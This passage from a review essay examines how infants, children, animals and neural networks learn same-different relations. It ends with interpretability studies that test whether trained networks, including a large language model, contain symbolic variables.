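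The older children's averages combine two kinds of performance. Seven of the 24 five-year-olds got all eight pair trials right, and the other 17 were not reliably better than chance. Almost all the children with perfect scores explained their choices by the relation, usually with the words "same" or "different", as in "the two on this card are the same". None of the others did, and they said things like "because this one is round". In the test with three odd icons, the four-year-olds' success came entirely from seven children who were right every time.

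Hochmann and colleagues conclude that younger children rely on entropy, or on a continuous variable correlated with it, and that more children use the relation itself as they get older. They acknowledge that they did not run all the controls the animal researchers did. The children's data do not show, for example, that different mixtures with the same entropy have the same effect.

They also suggest that the words "same" and "different" cannot simply mean "entropy 0" and "entropy above 0" for children, because nearly all four-year-olds understand the words but at most 37% could match arrays with entropies of 0 and 1. They take failure at matching as a sign that a child cannot see the difference. But most four-year-olds also fail to match pairs that they can correctly call "same" and "different", so a child may see a difference without thinking to match by it.

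### Placeholders without a symbol for "same"

One symbolic account of why some tasks are harder is that infants have some parts of a symbol system but lack a symbol for the relation. In *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy*, Hochmann (2022) proposes that an infant represents two identical things as (X X), where X is a placeholder that any item can fill. This represents sameness by repeating the placeholder, without a separate symbol for "same".

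With this format, an infant can recognize a pair of cups and then a pair of ducks, because X can stand for a cup at one moment and a duck at the next. But X cannot stand for both at once, so the infant cannot match two cups to two ducks. Three identical things need (X X X) and four need (X X X X), so the representation should fail when there are more items than the infant can hold in memory (three or four at this age). Each pattern also has a fixed length, so none can mean "all the same".

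Hochmann tested the last two predictions on 192 infants aged 10 to 12 months. The infants watched a cartoon character and listened to short sequences of syllables while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen at unexpected events. In one group, three-quarters of the sequences repeated a single syllable, as in "ba ba ba ba", and the rest ended in a different one, as in "nu nu nu la". A control group heard both kinds equally often, so it had no reason to expect repetition. If the first group's pupils widened more at the odd syllable than the control group's, the first group must have learned to expect the syllables to match.

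With four syllables, the odd sequences widened the first group's pupils by 0.040 millimeters more than the uniform ones did. In the control group, the uniform sequences widened pupils more, by 0.030 millimeters. With five or six syllables, the two groups did not reliably differ. But when the odd syllable came fourth in a sequence of six ("lo lo lo me lo lo"), the first group reacted strongly and the control group did not. Infants also showed no sign of expecting repetition when the length of the uniform sequences varied from two to four syllables.

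Entropy does not predict these results. The groups differed on "lo lo lo me lo lo" but not on a six-syllable sequence with the odd syllable at the end, although both have an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Uniform sequences have an entropy of 0 at any length, so varying the length should not have made the task harder for an infant who was tracking entropy. The number of items also has opposite effects in the two accounts, since more icons make an array easier for a solver that responds to variety, while more syllables make a sequence harder for a solver that fills placeholders.

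The evidence for a limit of exactly four is thin, however. Each group had only 16 infants. The overall effect of the number of syllables was barely significant (p = 0.047), and a Bayesian test favored no effect of number by nearly four to one. Direct comparisons of four syllables with five and with six did favor a difference, by about four to one and five to one. But part of the effect with four syllables came from the control group, whose pupils unexpectedly widened more for uniform sequences. Given how the looking-time experiments with seven-month-olds fared in large replications, this result needs a replication too.

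Hochmann considers whether infants have a symbol for "same", S, and lack only the concept "all". Such an infant could represent two identical syllables as S, three as SS and four as SSS. It would then always hear S and should be surprised by "lo lo me", but the infants who heard varying lengths were not. Hochmann admits that the changing lengths may simply have distracted them.

### Trying the wrong hypothesis first

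Solvers can also fail at a relation they can represent. Kroupin and Carey think relational matching requires a symbol for "same", but they don't think every failure shows that the symbol is missing. Someone who has to work out what "goes with" means in a matching task will try some possibilities before others. A child who looks first for a shared object or shape may never consider the relation.

Adults provide some of the best evidence for this view. Nobody doubts that they have a concept of sameness, yet they find some same-different tasks much harder than others. In a 2013 experiment by Leyre Castro and Wasserman, 21% of adults failed to learn which of two responses went with 16 identical icons and which with 16 different ones. With pairs, 52% failed to learn the rule within 48 trials. By contrast, 99% of the adults whom Hochmann and colleagues tested on 16-icon relational matching got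 the first trial right. Matching may have been much easier because it presents a uniform array and a varied one together, which encourages comparison.

This account predicts that training can produce success without teaching the concept, as long as it changes what the solver looks for. Kroupin and Carey found that four-year-olds passed the standard relational task after training designed to change what they looked for. The crow results also fit, since the crows' earlier training had taught them to match displays in several different respects. The baboons' rapid relearning fits too, although almost any theory of learning would predict it.

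Zhu (2025), in *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, made the relation harder to see. Two pictures counted as "same" if they showed the same kind of animal, such as a standing cat and a lying cat, and as "different" if they showed different kinds, such as a monkey and a sheep. Four-year-olds scored 52% overall. After training in which the experimenter labeled the animals with nouns, a separate group of four-year-olds scored 76% on the test trials and five-year-olds scored 82%, but three-year-olds stayed at chance.

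Nouns helped children with unfamiliar kinds, but adjectives did not. Zhu infers that nouns draw children's attention to kinds, and that hearing a repeated word is not enough. The evidence is clearer for five-year-olds, who scored 76% on the test with nouns and 57% with adjectives. Four-year-olds scored 61% and 59%, and the advantage of nouns appeared mainly in their training trials.

Words for the relation may also help, as the results from token-trained chimpanzees suggest. Pepperberg (2021), in *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*, argues from work with Grey parrots that animals with some grasp of symbols probably process information differently. Hochmann knows of no child who passed the relational task without knowing the words "same" and "different". But nearly all four-year-olds know these words, and most of the four-year-olds that Hochmann and colleagues tested failed the task,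 so having a symbol for the relation is not enough to pass it. The crows and baboons had no such words or tokens.

This account lets a researcher explain any failure by saying that the solver tried the wrong hypothesis. Without independent evidence of what the solver was trying, that is as circular as explaining every success by a symbol. Children's explanations provide some of this evidence, and so do wrong answers that share an object with the sample, because a solver who is matching objects will keep choosing them.

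### Weighing rules by how much they allow

Frank and Tenenbaum's 2011 models, which have the relation "same" built in, make the idea of competing hypotheses precise. They simulate how infants and adults learn patterns of syllables. The simulated learner starts with a set of possible rules and scores each one against the sentences it hears. A rule that allows fewer sentences gets a higher score for each one that fits, because the fit is less likely to be a coincidence.

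Suppose a language has eight syllables. The rule ABA, where A and B differ, allows 8 × 7 = 56 sentences. The narrower rule "any other syllable, then 'di', then the first syllable again" allows only seven. If a learner hears "le di le", the sentence has probability 1/56 under ABA and 1/7 under the narrow rule, so the evidence favors the narrow rule by a factor of 8. After three such sentences, the factor is 8³ = 512. But a single sentence such as "wi je wi" rules out the narrow rule. A learner who reasons this way should generalize ABA to new syllables when the middle syllable varies but not when it is always "di", which is what Gerken found in nine-month-olds.

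In these models, difficulty therefore depends on which other rules compete with the right one, how much evidence the learner has heard, and how well the learner remembers it. One model, for instance, allows for noisy input.

The same reasoning might extend to pigeons. A bird could learn its training pairs as a list or as a rule. A list for eight pictures has 64 entries, and one for 256 pictures has 65,536, so a learner that prefers short descriptions should switch to the rule as the set grows. This explains why more pictures help, but not why the switch should come later for pigeons than for magpies. The modeler could give pigeons a stronger initial preference for lists, but would need evidence for it other than the pigeons' scores.

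### Graded representations

In the accounts with placeholders and competing rules, representations are discrete, and difficulty comes from sources such as memory or competition. Wasserman, Castro and Fagot argued in 2017 for more continuity, with same-different concepts developing out of the perception of variety in humans as in other animals. Wasserman and Young had already suggested that even for adults, "same" might mean no variety and "different" might mean some variety. Carstensen and Frank take a similar view.

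If the representations are graded, success should come in degrees. Solvers should do better with larger contrasts, transfer should be partial before it is complete, and species should differ in how much training they need rather than in whether they have the concept. The animal results fit this pattern. Nutcrackers' transfer rises steadily as the training set doubles, and pigeons and monkeys follow similar curves that start lower. Humans are not always categorical either. The two adults Fagot and colleagues tested alongside baboons also seemed to sort arrays by entropy.

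The children with perfect scores are harder to explain this way. If understanding of "same" grew gradually, we would expect many five-year-olds to get six or seven of the eight trials right, not one group with perfect scores and another close to chance. The 98 adults in Hochmann and colleagues' study also did not follow the gradual curve that entropy predicts. Some called every array with an odd icon "different", while the rest seemed to judge whether a mixed array was closer to all-same or all-different.

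But the shape of a curve is weak evidence about what is inside the solver. A graded internal quantity can produce all-or-none behavior if the solver responds only when that quantity passes a threshold, and a group of all-or-none learners can have a smooth average. The nutcrackers' 66% after eight pictures could mean that every bird partly grasped the relation, or that half the birds had mastered it and scored about 82% while the other half guessed. To tell these apart, researchers need each animal's scores on new items throughout training.

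The graded view also doesn't predict how many pictures a species will need. It is consistent with pigeons needing more than magpies or the reverse, and it doesn't explain why either species should need a hundred or more. To predict such a number, a theory has to specify how each training example changes the solver's internal states. Researchers can't yet observe these changes in a pigeon, but they can in an artificial neural network.

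## Neural networks that learn equality without built-in symbols

The way training changes a network's weights explains why the networks Marcus studied failed on new items, and it suggests how to build networks that succeed.

### One unit for each item

Many early networks used one-hot inputs, which give each item its own unit. A network that takes pairs of letters has 26 input units for the first letter and 26 for the second. The letter C sets the third unit in its group to 1 and the other 25 to 0.

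Backpropagation changes a weight by the product of a small step size, an error signal from the unit the weight leads to, and the value of the input unit it comes from. If the input value is 0, the weight doesn't change, however large the error. A network trained only on the letters A to X therefore never changes the weights from the units for Y and Z. Those weights keep their random starting values, so the network's answer to YY depends on them.

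Geiger and colleagues point out that codes made of properties have a milder form of this problem. Suppose a code has separate units for red, blue, square and circle. A network trained on a red square and a blue circle can handle a blue square, because both properties appeared in training. But if no circle appeared in training, the circle unit was always 0, so its weights were never trained, and the network must use them for every circle in the test. A single unit for height avoids this, because every item has some height and so helps train that unit's weights.

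Marcus's copying network, which was trained only on even numbers, had an input unit of this kind for the last digit. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) attributes the network's failure on a task that people can do to a difference in learning biases. People find it natural to apply the same copying operation to every digit, but a standard network has no bias towards doing so. A designer can add one by making the network share weights between positions, as convolutional networks do when they apply the same filters across an image.

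### Spreading identity over all the units

Geiger and colleagues instead changed the inputs, spreading each item's identity over all the units. In the simplest version of these non-featural inputs, each item is a list of random numbers, such as (0.3, −0.8, 0.5). No unit stands for red or for the letter Y, and no unit stays at zero throughout training, so a new item uses weights that training has already adjusted.

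This explanation is nearly right, but it leaves out a condition. Take three items with the codes A = (2, 2, 1), B = (−2, 1, 2) and C = (1, −2, 2), and suppose that a network trains only on A and B. Each training step changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by some multiple of the current item's code, so the total change is some amount of A plus some amount of B. If it is 0.1 × A + 0.3 × B, the three weights change by −0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. All of them have moved. But the unit's response to C changes by

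1 × (−0.4) + (−2) × 0.5 + 2 × 0.7 = 0

Training has not changed the unit's response to C, just as if C had a unit of its own. This is because the three codes are at right angles to each other. Apart from their length, they are rotated one-hot codes.

The obstacle disappears when the training items vary enough to cover every direction. Any list of ten numbers is a weighted sum of ten others, as long as those ten point in independent directions. So after a network trains on many random items of ten numbers each, no new item of that length can be at right angles to all of them. One-hot codes never satisfy this condition, because each new item uses a unit that no training item used.

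### A theorem about identity effects

In linguistics, an identity effect occurs when a form is acceptable only if two of its parts are identical. In English, for instance, "salad salad" can mean an ordinary lettuce salad and not a fruit salad, and a listener has to recognize the repeated word to understand it. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) argues that the usual explanations of why networks fail at such rules are informal. Critics said that networks "do not instantiate variables", but nobody had defined this well enough to check it for a given algorithm. The paper instead gives an argument from symmetry, which Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) developed further in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*.

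Suppose a learner trains on two-letter words. AA, GG, LL and MM are good, and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people then say at once that YY is good and YZ is bad. Let D be the training data, meaning each word with its rating, and let L(D, w) be the rating that the learner gives to word w after training on D. Let τ be a transformation of words, and let τ(D) be the training data with every word transformed and every rating left alone. The theorem has two conditions:

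1. τ(D) = D, so the transformation leaves the training data as it was.
2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so transforming both the training data and the test word makes no difference to the rating.

If both conditions hold, then L(D, τ(w)) = L(D, w), so the learner gives a word and its transformed version the same rating. This is because L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) by the first condition, and L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w) by the second.

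For the letters, let τ swap Y and Z when they come second in a word and leave all other words unchanged, so that YY becomes YZ. The first condition holds because no training word contains Y or Z. The second depends on the learner. With one-hot codes, τ swaps two input units. If the network draws both units' starting weights at random in the same way, it makes no difference which unit stands for Y. YY and YZ must then get the same spread of ratings over many training runs, and a single network can rate both correctly only by luck.

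Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove that the second condition holds for feedforward networks of any depth trained by ordinary gradient descent, as long as τ only rotates or reflects the codes. This covers one-hot codes and rotated ones. The proof assumes smooth functions, which excludes units that replace negative totals with zero, so the researchers also tested the result by experiment.

They trained networks on the 24 words AA to XX and on 48 words with two different letters, 40 times for each of three ways of coding the letters. With one-hot codes and with randomly rotated ones, the networks learned the training words but showed no pattern on words made of Y and Z. In the third code, each letter was a random combination of three active units out of 26. Here the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though they were far from reliable. The theorem does not apply to this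 code, because swapping Y and Z is no longer a rotation or reflection. Recurrent networks, which read the letters one at a time, showed the same pattern more weakly.

In a further experiment, one network learned to recognize handwritten digits and output ten probabilities, one for each digit. A second network learned from these probabilities to judge whether two images showed the same digit, training only on the digits 0 to 7. It did better on 8s and 9s, which it had not trained on, when the first network had trained for one pass through its data than when it had trained for twelve. The longer training improved recognition but brought the probabilities closer to a one-hot code, which made the relation harder to generalize.

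The theorem covers any learner that meets its two conditions, whether or not it is a neural network. To avoid its conclusion, a learner needs richer data or some initial tendency to treat YY differently from YZ. A built-in predicate for "same" is only one way to provide that tendency. Another is to add units that compare the two inputs. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) reports that these units gave almost perfect generalization even with little training data. Without them, greater depth and a different input code brought only some improvement. Geiger and colleagues reply that such experiments used only featural codes, and that standard networks with non-featural codes do not need the extra units.

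### Learning equality from examples

Geiger and colleagues tested this in four experiments. The results come from the best of several training settings, averaged over 20 runs.

| Task | Network | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | One hidden layer | About 1,000 |
| ABA sequences | Recurrent | Tens of thousands, including repeats |
| Hierarchical equality | One hidden layer | Nearly 100,000 |
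| Hierarchical equality | Two hidden layers | More than 20,000 |
| Hierarchical equality | Network already trained on pairs | Up to 2,000 more |

In the first experiment, the network received pairs of random ten-number lists, each representing an item. The two lists were identical in half the pairs, and no pair appeared twice. The network did better than chance on new items almost immediately and was nearly perfect after about 1,000 examples. It learned faster when the lists had some structure, which Geiger and colleagues created by first training a network to sort the items by up to ten arbitrary yes-or-no properties and letting this training change the lists. They compare this pretraining to the perceptual experience that an infant or animal brings to an experiment.

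In the second experiment, a recurrent network learned ABA sequences without being told that any sequence was wrong. This addresses Marcus's old objection that infants hear only correct examples. The test used items absent from training, which a standard language model could not produce because it chooses each next item from its training list. Geiger and colleagues therefore had the network output a vector (a list of numbers) and took its choice to be the item with the closest vector. After training on all 380 ABA sequences possible with 20 items, the network received a new first item and had to produce any different item, then the first one again.

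The network succeeded, but only after tens of thousands of training examples, or dozens of passes through the same 380 sequences. It was nearly perfect on the training sequences long before that. Structured codes did not help. The infants in the study by Marcus et al. heard 48 sentences, so the network is a poor model of what those infants were supposed to have done. It is also unclear what a good model should reproduce, since the large replications found no sign that infants learn these patterns under such conditions.

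The third experiment tested hierarchical equality by giving the network all four items at once. Geiger and colleagues suspected that a single hidden layer was too shallow to work out the two inner relations and then compare them. With a second layer, the network did need only about a fifth as many examples. Structured codes reduced the number further, to somewhat more than 10,000.

In the fourth experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network on pairs and then applied the same weights three times to the hierarchical task. The network compared the first two items, then the other two, and then the hidden-layer values from those two comparisons. It performed above chance with no training on this task, even though it had never compared such values in training.

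The head start was uneven, though. Before further training, the network was usually right when one pair was "same" and the other "different", but usually wrong when both pairs showed the same relation. A bias towards answering "no" would produce this pattern. The pattern probably arose because two "different" pairs rarely produce identical hidden values, which is also why the small hand-set network failed at this task. Recognizing that AB goes with CD is half of what Premack's test requires, and these cases remained the hardest for the network even after more training.

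### What the researchers supplied

These networks had no built-in predicate for "same", but the way their inputs were encoded helped them. Each item came with its own fixed code, so the network never had to find the items in a scene, separate them from each other, or recognize one from a new angle. An item also had the same code whether it came first or second. This consistency greatly simplified the task, because the network only had to determine whether two lists of numbers matched.

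Geiger and colleagues also wired the reused parts together by hand. They knew that the hierarchical task consists of two small comparisons and a larger one, and they routed the items accordingly, so the fourth network did not discover this structure itself. They acknowledge that they have no theory of how a learner might come to combine its skills in this way. The network's success shows that one comparison skill can serve at both levels. This makes it easier to understand how crows with practice at simple matching could pass a relational test, although a crow has to work out for itself that the old skill applies.

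The networks also need far more examples than people do. When Hochmann and colleagues tested adults on relational matching with 16-icon arrays, nearly all of them got the first trial right. The gap with other animals is smaller. Two successful baboons needed 15,400 and 17,900 trials, while the two-layer network needed 20,000 or more examples. That comparison is loose, because the baboons already had years of experience and the network started with random weights. The number of examples needed also changed with the number of layers and the item codes, and Tong and Pehlevan link it to how much training alters a network's internal representations.

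### Same or different in images

Image tasks test whether a network can learn equality when its input is not already divided into items. The network receives only the brightness or color of each pixel, so it has to find the two shapes before it can compare them.

Early results were poor. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, tested nine small convolutional networks on 23 visual puzzles, using a million training images for each. The networks did consistently worse on puzzles about sameness than on puzzles about spatial relations. Because the puzzles also looked different, Kim and colleagues then asked two questions about a single set of images. Each image contained two small patterns of black and white squares, and the network had to judge either whether the two patterns were arranged horizontally or vertically, or whether they were identical.

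The networks learned the spatial question immediately in every run. On sameness, a run either jumped suddenly from chance to high accuracy or never improved, even after 20 million images. Once the images were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half the runs never improved. Enlarging the patterns did not have this effect, although larger patterns allow many more possible items. Kim and colleagues suspect that the networks were learning templates that subtract one region of the image from another. Such a template works for any pattern, but each arrangement of the two positions needs its own, and a larger image allows more arrangements. When Kim and colleagues fed each pattern in separately, the task became easy. This fits the success with ready-made items and suggests that much of the difficulty came from separating the items rather than comparing them.

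Other groups soon found that deeper networks could learn the same puzzles. In reply, Puebla and Bowers (2021), in *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?*, asked whether these networks had learned the relation or only what the training images looked like. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to recognize objects in photographs, and trained it on pairs of randomly drawn closed curves. It did excellently on new curves and well on polygons, which resemble them, but poorly on arrows, pairs of vertical lines, and shapes in random colors. Training it on every style of image except the one being tested helped with most styles, but much less with these three. Puebla and Bowers conclude that the network's success depended on pixel-level similarity between the training and test images, and that it had not learned the abstract relation.

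More recent work shows that the training method was partly responsible for the limit. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, took the same kind of small network that Kim and colleagues had tested and trained it on ten styles of image. After ordinary training on all ten, average accuracy was close to 50%. They then trained networks of the same design on the same images by meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights so that it learns well from a few examples. In each round, a copy of the network trains on four to ten labeled images and is tested on three new ones. The algorithm then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do better on the new images after training.

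The six-layer network reached almost perfect accuracy on all ten styles. When Gupta and colleagues left one style out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for all but three styles: arrows, lines, and a set in which the "different" shapes were scrambled versions of each other. Even on lines, the hardest style, the network was above chance. Gupta and colleagues suggest that meta-learning encourages abstraction because the angles of particular shapes rarely help with the next set of images, but sameness does. The test was easier than showing a pigeon each new picture once, because the network could first practice on a few labeled examples of the new style.

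Gupta and colleagues also note that vision transformers, which are larger networks of a different design, have begun to generalize sameness to new kinds of image after pretraining on photographs. All the networks in these studies are small next to the vision systems of late 2026, so their failures don't show that current systems would fail. Their failures also don't support the claim that networks without built-in symbols can't learn the relation, because the same small design could fail or succeed depending on how it was trained.

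### What a working network proves

Several networks have learned equality and applied it to new items without a built-in symbol for "same". Either the task does not require symbols, or training can produce them in a network that started with none.

It does not follow that minds work like these networks. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine this inference in neuroscience, where researchers often compare a network's activity with brain scans or its answers with people's. They find that many researchers seem to reason as follows:

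1. If a model matches human data, then it does what humans do.
2. This model matches human data.
3. So this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think that nobody would accept the first premise if someone stated it openly. Researchers actually believe the reverse, that if a model does what humans do, it will match human data. Given that premise, a match doesn't prove that the model does what humans do, because a model that works quite differently might match the data too. Inferring it anyway is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when someone may have washed the street.

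Guest and Martin illustrate the point with two clocks that have identical faces, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both show the time, but taking the digital clock apart will not teach you how the clockwork one runs. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for cases where different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. The EQ program and the hand-set network are a clear example.

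The argument from success to symbols can fail in the same way. Honeybees with a symbol for "same" would pass a matching test, and honeybees do pass, but it doesn't follow that they have the symbol. That conclusion also requires the premise that only symbols could produce the success, which the networks undermine. But the failure of this argument does not show that the mind lacks symbols. A person might judge sameness with a discrete symbol even though a network can do so without one.

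Guest and Martin also point out a double standard: researchers treat a match with human data as support for a network, but tend to treat a mismatch as a sign that the network needs adjusting. For example, changes to a photograph too small for a person to see can make a network label a panda as a gibbon, yet few researchers infer that the network does not see as people do. For equality, a consistent standard would count it against the networks that they trained on tens of thousands of sequences when people had only 48 sentences, and on 20,000 examples when adults succeeded on the first trial. Mistakes about nearly identical items are weaker evidence against the networks, since people also overlook differences that are small enough.

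A match between networks and people can still be evidence, and the networks of Geiger and colleagues reproduce more than people's success. Hierarchical equality is harder for them than equality of pairs, earlier training on pairs helps, and they do worst when both pairs are "different", which Geiger and colleagues say agrees with behavioral experiments. But a symbolic account with limited memory would also predict that two steps are harder than one. The number of training examples should distinguish the accounts better, because a solver that already has the predicate "same" has no obvious reason to need a thousand pairs to learn a task that uses it.

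## Whether trained networks contain symbols after all

A network that starts training without a symbol for "same" may have one by the end. More tests with new items can't show whether it does, because solvers with and without the symbol may give the same answers. But researchers have much better access to a neural network than to a brain. They can read the value of every unit, change some of those values in the middle of a computation, and see what happens to the output. This lets them test directly whether an internal state has the causal role of one of the rule's variables.

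### Swapping part of one computation into another

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on hierarchical equality. It used a small network of a kind that Geiger and colleagues had already shown could learn the task. The network has three hidden layers and takes in four items, each a list of random numbers. It gives the right answer even for items it did not see in training.

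Their hypothesis was that the network does what psychologists usually suppose people do. It would first compute two true/false variables, L for whether the left pair matches and R for whether the right pair matches, and then output "yes" if L and R agree. A single test of this hypothesis might go as follows:

1. Take a base input, such as AA with BC. According to the hypothesis, L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
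2. Take a source input, such as DE with FF. Here L is false and R is true, so the answer is again "no".
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer if L took its value from the source while everything else stayed as in the base. L and R would then both be false, so the answer would be "yes".
4. Run the network on the source and record the part of its hidden state that supposedly holds L. Then run it on the base, and overwrite that part with the recorded values.
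5. Check whether the network now outputs "yes".

Neither input leads to "yes" on its own, so the network can't pass this test by carrying over the source's answer. The swap is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect. Guessing would give about 50%. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible swaps have the same effects in the network as in the algorithm. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that predicts both the network's ordinary answers and the effects of interfering with it.

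Finding where the network holds L is difficult because training usually spreads information across units that serve several purposes, so there may be no group of units that holds only L. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), researchers typically consider it too strong to assume that each variable lines up with particular neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "P and Q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The output is the sum of the two units minus 1.8, and a positive result means "true".

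Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Giving the base the source's value of P should make "P and Q" true. But copying the source's first hidden unit into the base gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false". If we first rotate both hidden states back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's first number with the source's then gives (1, 1), which we rotate forward again to (0.60, 1.28). The output is now 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, or "true". So the network holds P separately from Q, but along a direction that combines both units.

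Nobody knows the right rotation for the equality network beforehand, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and had an algorithm adjust the rotation until the swaps had the predicted effects as often as possible. They did this for three hypotheses about what the network computes on the way to its answer. The table gives each hypothesis's best score among six combinations of network size and number of dimensions swapped.

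| Hypothesis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It computes whether each pair matches (L and R) | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| It computes whether the left pair matches (L only) | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| It stores which item came first | 52% | 55% | 52% |

All three algorithms solve the task perfectly, so the network's ordinary answers could not show which one it used. The swap results clearly favor the algorithms that compute relations. By the third layer the swaps no longer work, perhaps because the network has already combined the two relations into an answer. Without a rotation, the evidence would have looked weak even in the first layer. A search over groups of whole units reached only 60% for L and R together, and the grouping closest to the learned rotation reached 73%.

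A high score could still be misleading, because the state that seems to hold L might contain the identities of the two items side by side, with later layers comparing them. To check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked for a part of the L state that held the first item's identity, and swaps of the best candidate scored 51%. They ran the same check on BERT, a language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT appeared to have a state for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal", but that state split almost perfectly into the two words' identities, with scores of up to 98%. The check can therefore expose a false relation, and it did not find one in the equality network.

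Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the network implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm. Two of them, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, had also worked on the earlier study that called such networks "non-symbolic". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the later study establishes the causal claim but not the symbol-system claim. L and R each take their input from fixed positions. The swaps don't show that the network uses one common code for "same" in both places, or that it could apply the relation to anything other than these four items.

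### Variables in a large language model

The same approach works on much larger networks. A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most such models are transformers, which process the text in many layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from those with large weights.

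In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on a written version of the patterns that Marcus et al. played to infants. Each prompt has two complete examples of ABA or ABB and an unfinished third. For instance, after "cup tree cup, moon rope moon, lamp fish", the correct next word is "lamp". The words were random, so the model could not rely on associations between particular words. It was right 95% of the time.

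Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do the work:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, act at the last word of each complete example. They give weight to the earlier word that matches it and pass on that word's place in the example instead of the word itself. In "cup tree cup" the last word is thereby marked as an A, and in "tree cup cup" as a B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They collect the marks from the complete examples and predict whether an A or a B comes next.
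- Retrieval heads, in the late layers, turn the predicted variable back into a word by copying whichever word fills that place in the unfinished example.

The main evidence comes from swapping head outputs between two prompts, an ABA prompt that ends in "lamp fish" and an ABB prompt that ends in "fish lamp". The correct answer to both is "lamp". If a head carries the variable, copying its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make the model treat the missing word as a B and answer "fish". If a head carries the word itself, the swap should change nothing. These swaps took effect at the last word of each complete example in the early layers and at the end of the prompt in the middle layers. To isolate the word from the variable, Yang and colleagues also swapped between prompts that followed the same rule and ended in the same two words, but in opposite orders. Those swaps took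 effect in the late layers.

The heads that these tests picked out also had the expected attention weights. At the third word of an example, the symbol abstraction heads gave most weight to the first word in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Yang and colleagues also found that, across prompts, symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads produced similar outputs mainly when the variable was the same, while retrieval heads did so mainly when the word was the same. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero, whereas disabling the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers did so only when almost all of them were off.

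Some independent evidence supports the middle stage. Other researchers, who were not looking for symbols, had already identified heads that carry a compact summary of the task a prompt sets. Yang and colleagues scored every head on how well it fits that description and on symbolic induction, and found a correlation of 0.82, so the two sets of heads are largely the same.

Yang and colleagues describe the three kinds of head as both necessary and sufficient for the task. This is a fair description of one model, but it doesn't show that the task requires them, since another network might solve it differently. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task, and these developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. Instead, the networks kept the last two words in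 separate parts of their internal state and then rotated that state by an amount that depended on the rule, which moved the right word to where the output layer reads it. Li and Webb attribute the symbolic part of this mechanism mainly to varied training data and not to the transformer's design.

The variables in Llama3-70B are also impure, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contain traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the subject matter of a problem affects how well language models reason about it, as it does with people. They see their results as evidence against the view that a network needs innate machinery for symbols, and as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's older claim that human-like thought needs symbols of some kind, innate or learned. The support for that claim is rather weak, because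 the results come from one model solving one task.

### Codes made of roles and fillers

The studies discussed so far look for particular variables. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test the more general hypothesis that networks represent structured inputs in a format that combines symbols. In this format, each element of a structure is a filler and its position is a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject.

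A small example shows why roles are needed. Let A, B and C have the codes 1, 2 and 3. If a network encoded a pair of letters by adding their codes, then CA, AC and BB would all be 4. Now give the first position the code (1, 0) and the second position (0, 1), multiply each letter by its position, and add the results:

CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

The codes now preserve order, and anyone who knows the role codes can recover each letter. Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's coauthors, introduced this scheme, called the tensor product representation, in 1987. In general, fillers and roles are both long lists of numbers, and a linear transformation may stretch and rotate the sum, so the structure can be present without being visible.

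McCoy and colleagues look for this structure in three steps. They guess the roles, such as positions counted from the left. They then adjust the filler codes, the role codes and the linear transformation until the resulting sums are as close as possible to the vectors the network produces. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with these sums and run the rest of the network. If the output is still correct, the sums contain the information that the rest of the network uses.

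The procedure can fail, which makes its successes informative. McCoy and colleagues tried it on ten small networks that reverse lists of letters. When each role recorded a letter's position from both ends of the list, the substitutes gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time in every network. Substitutes that recorded positions only from the left, or no positions at all, did badly.

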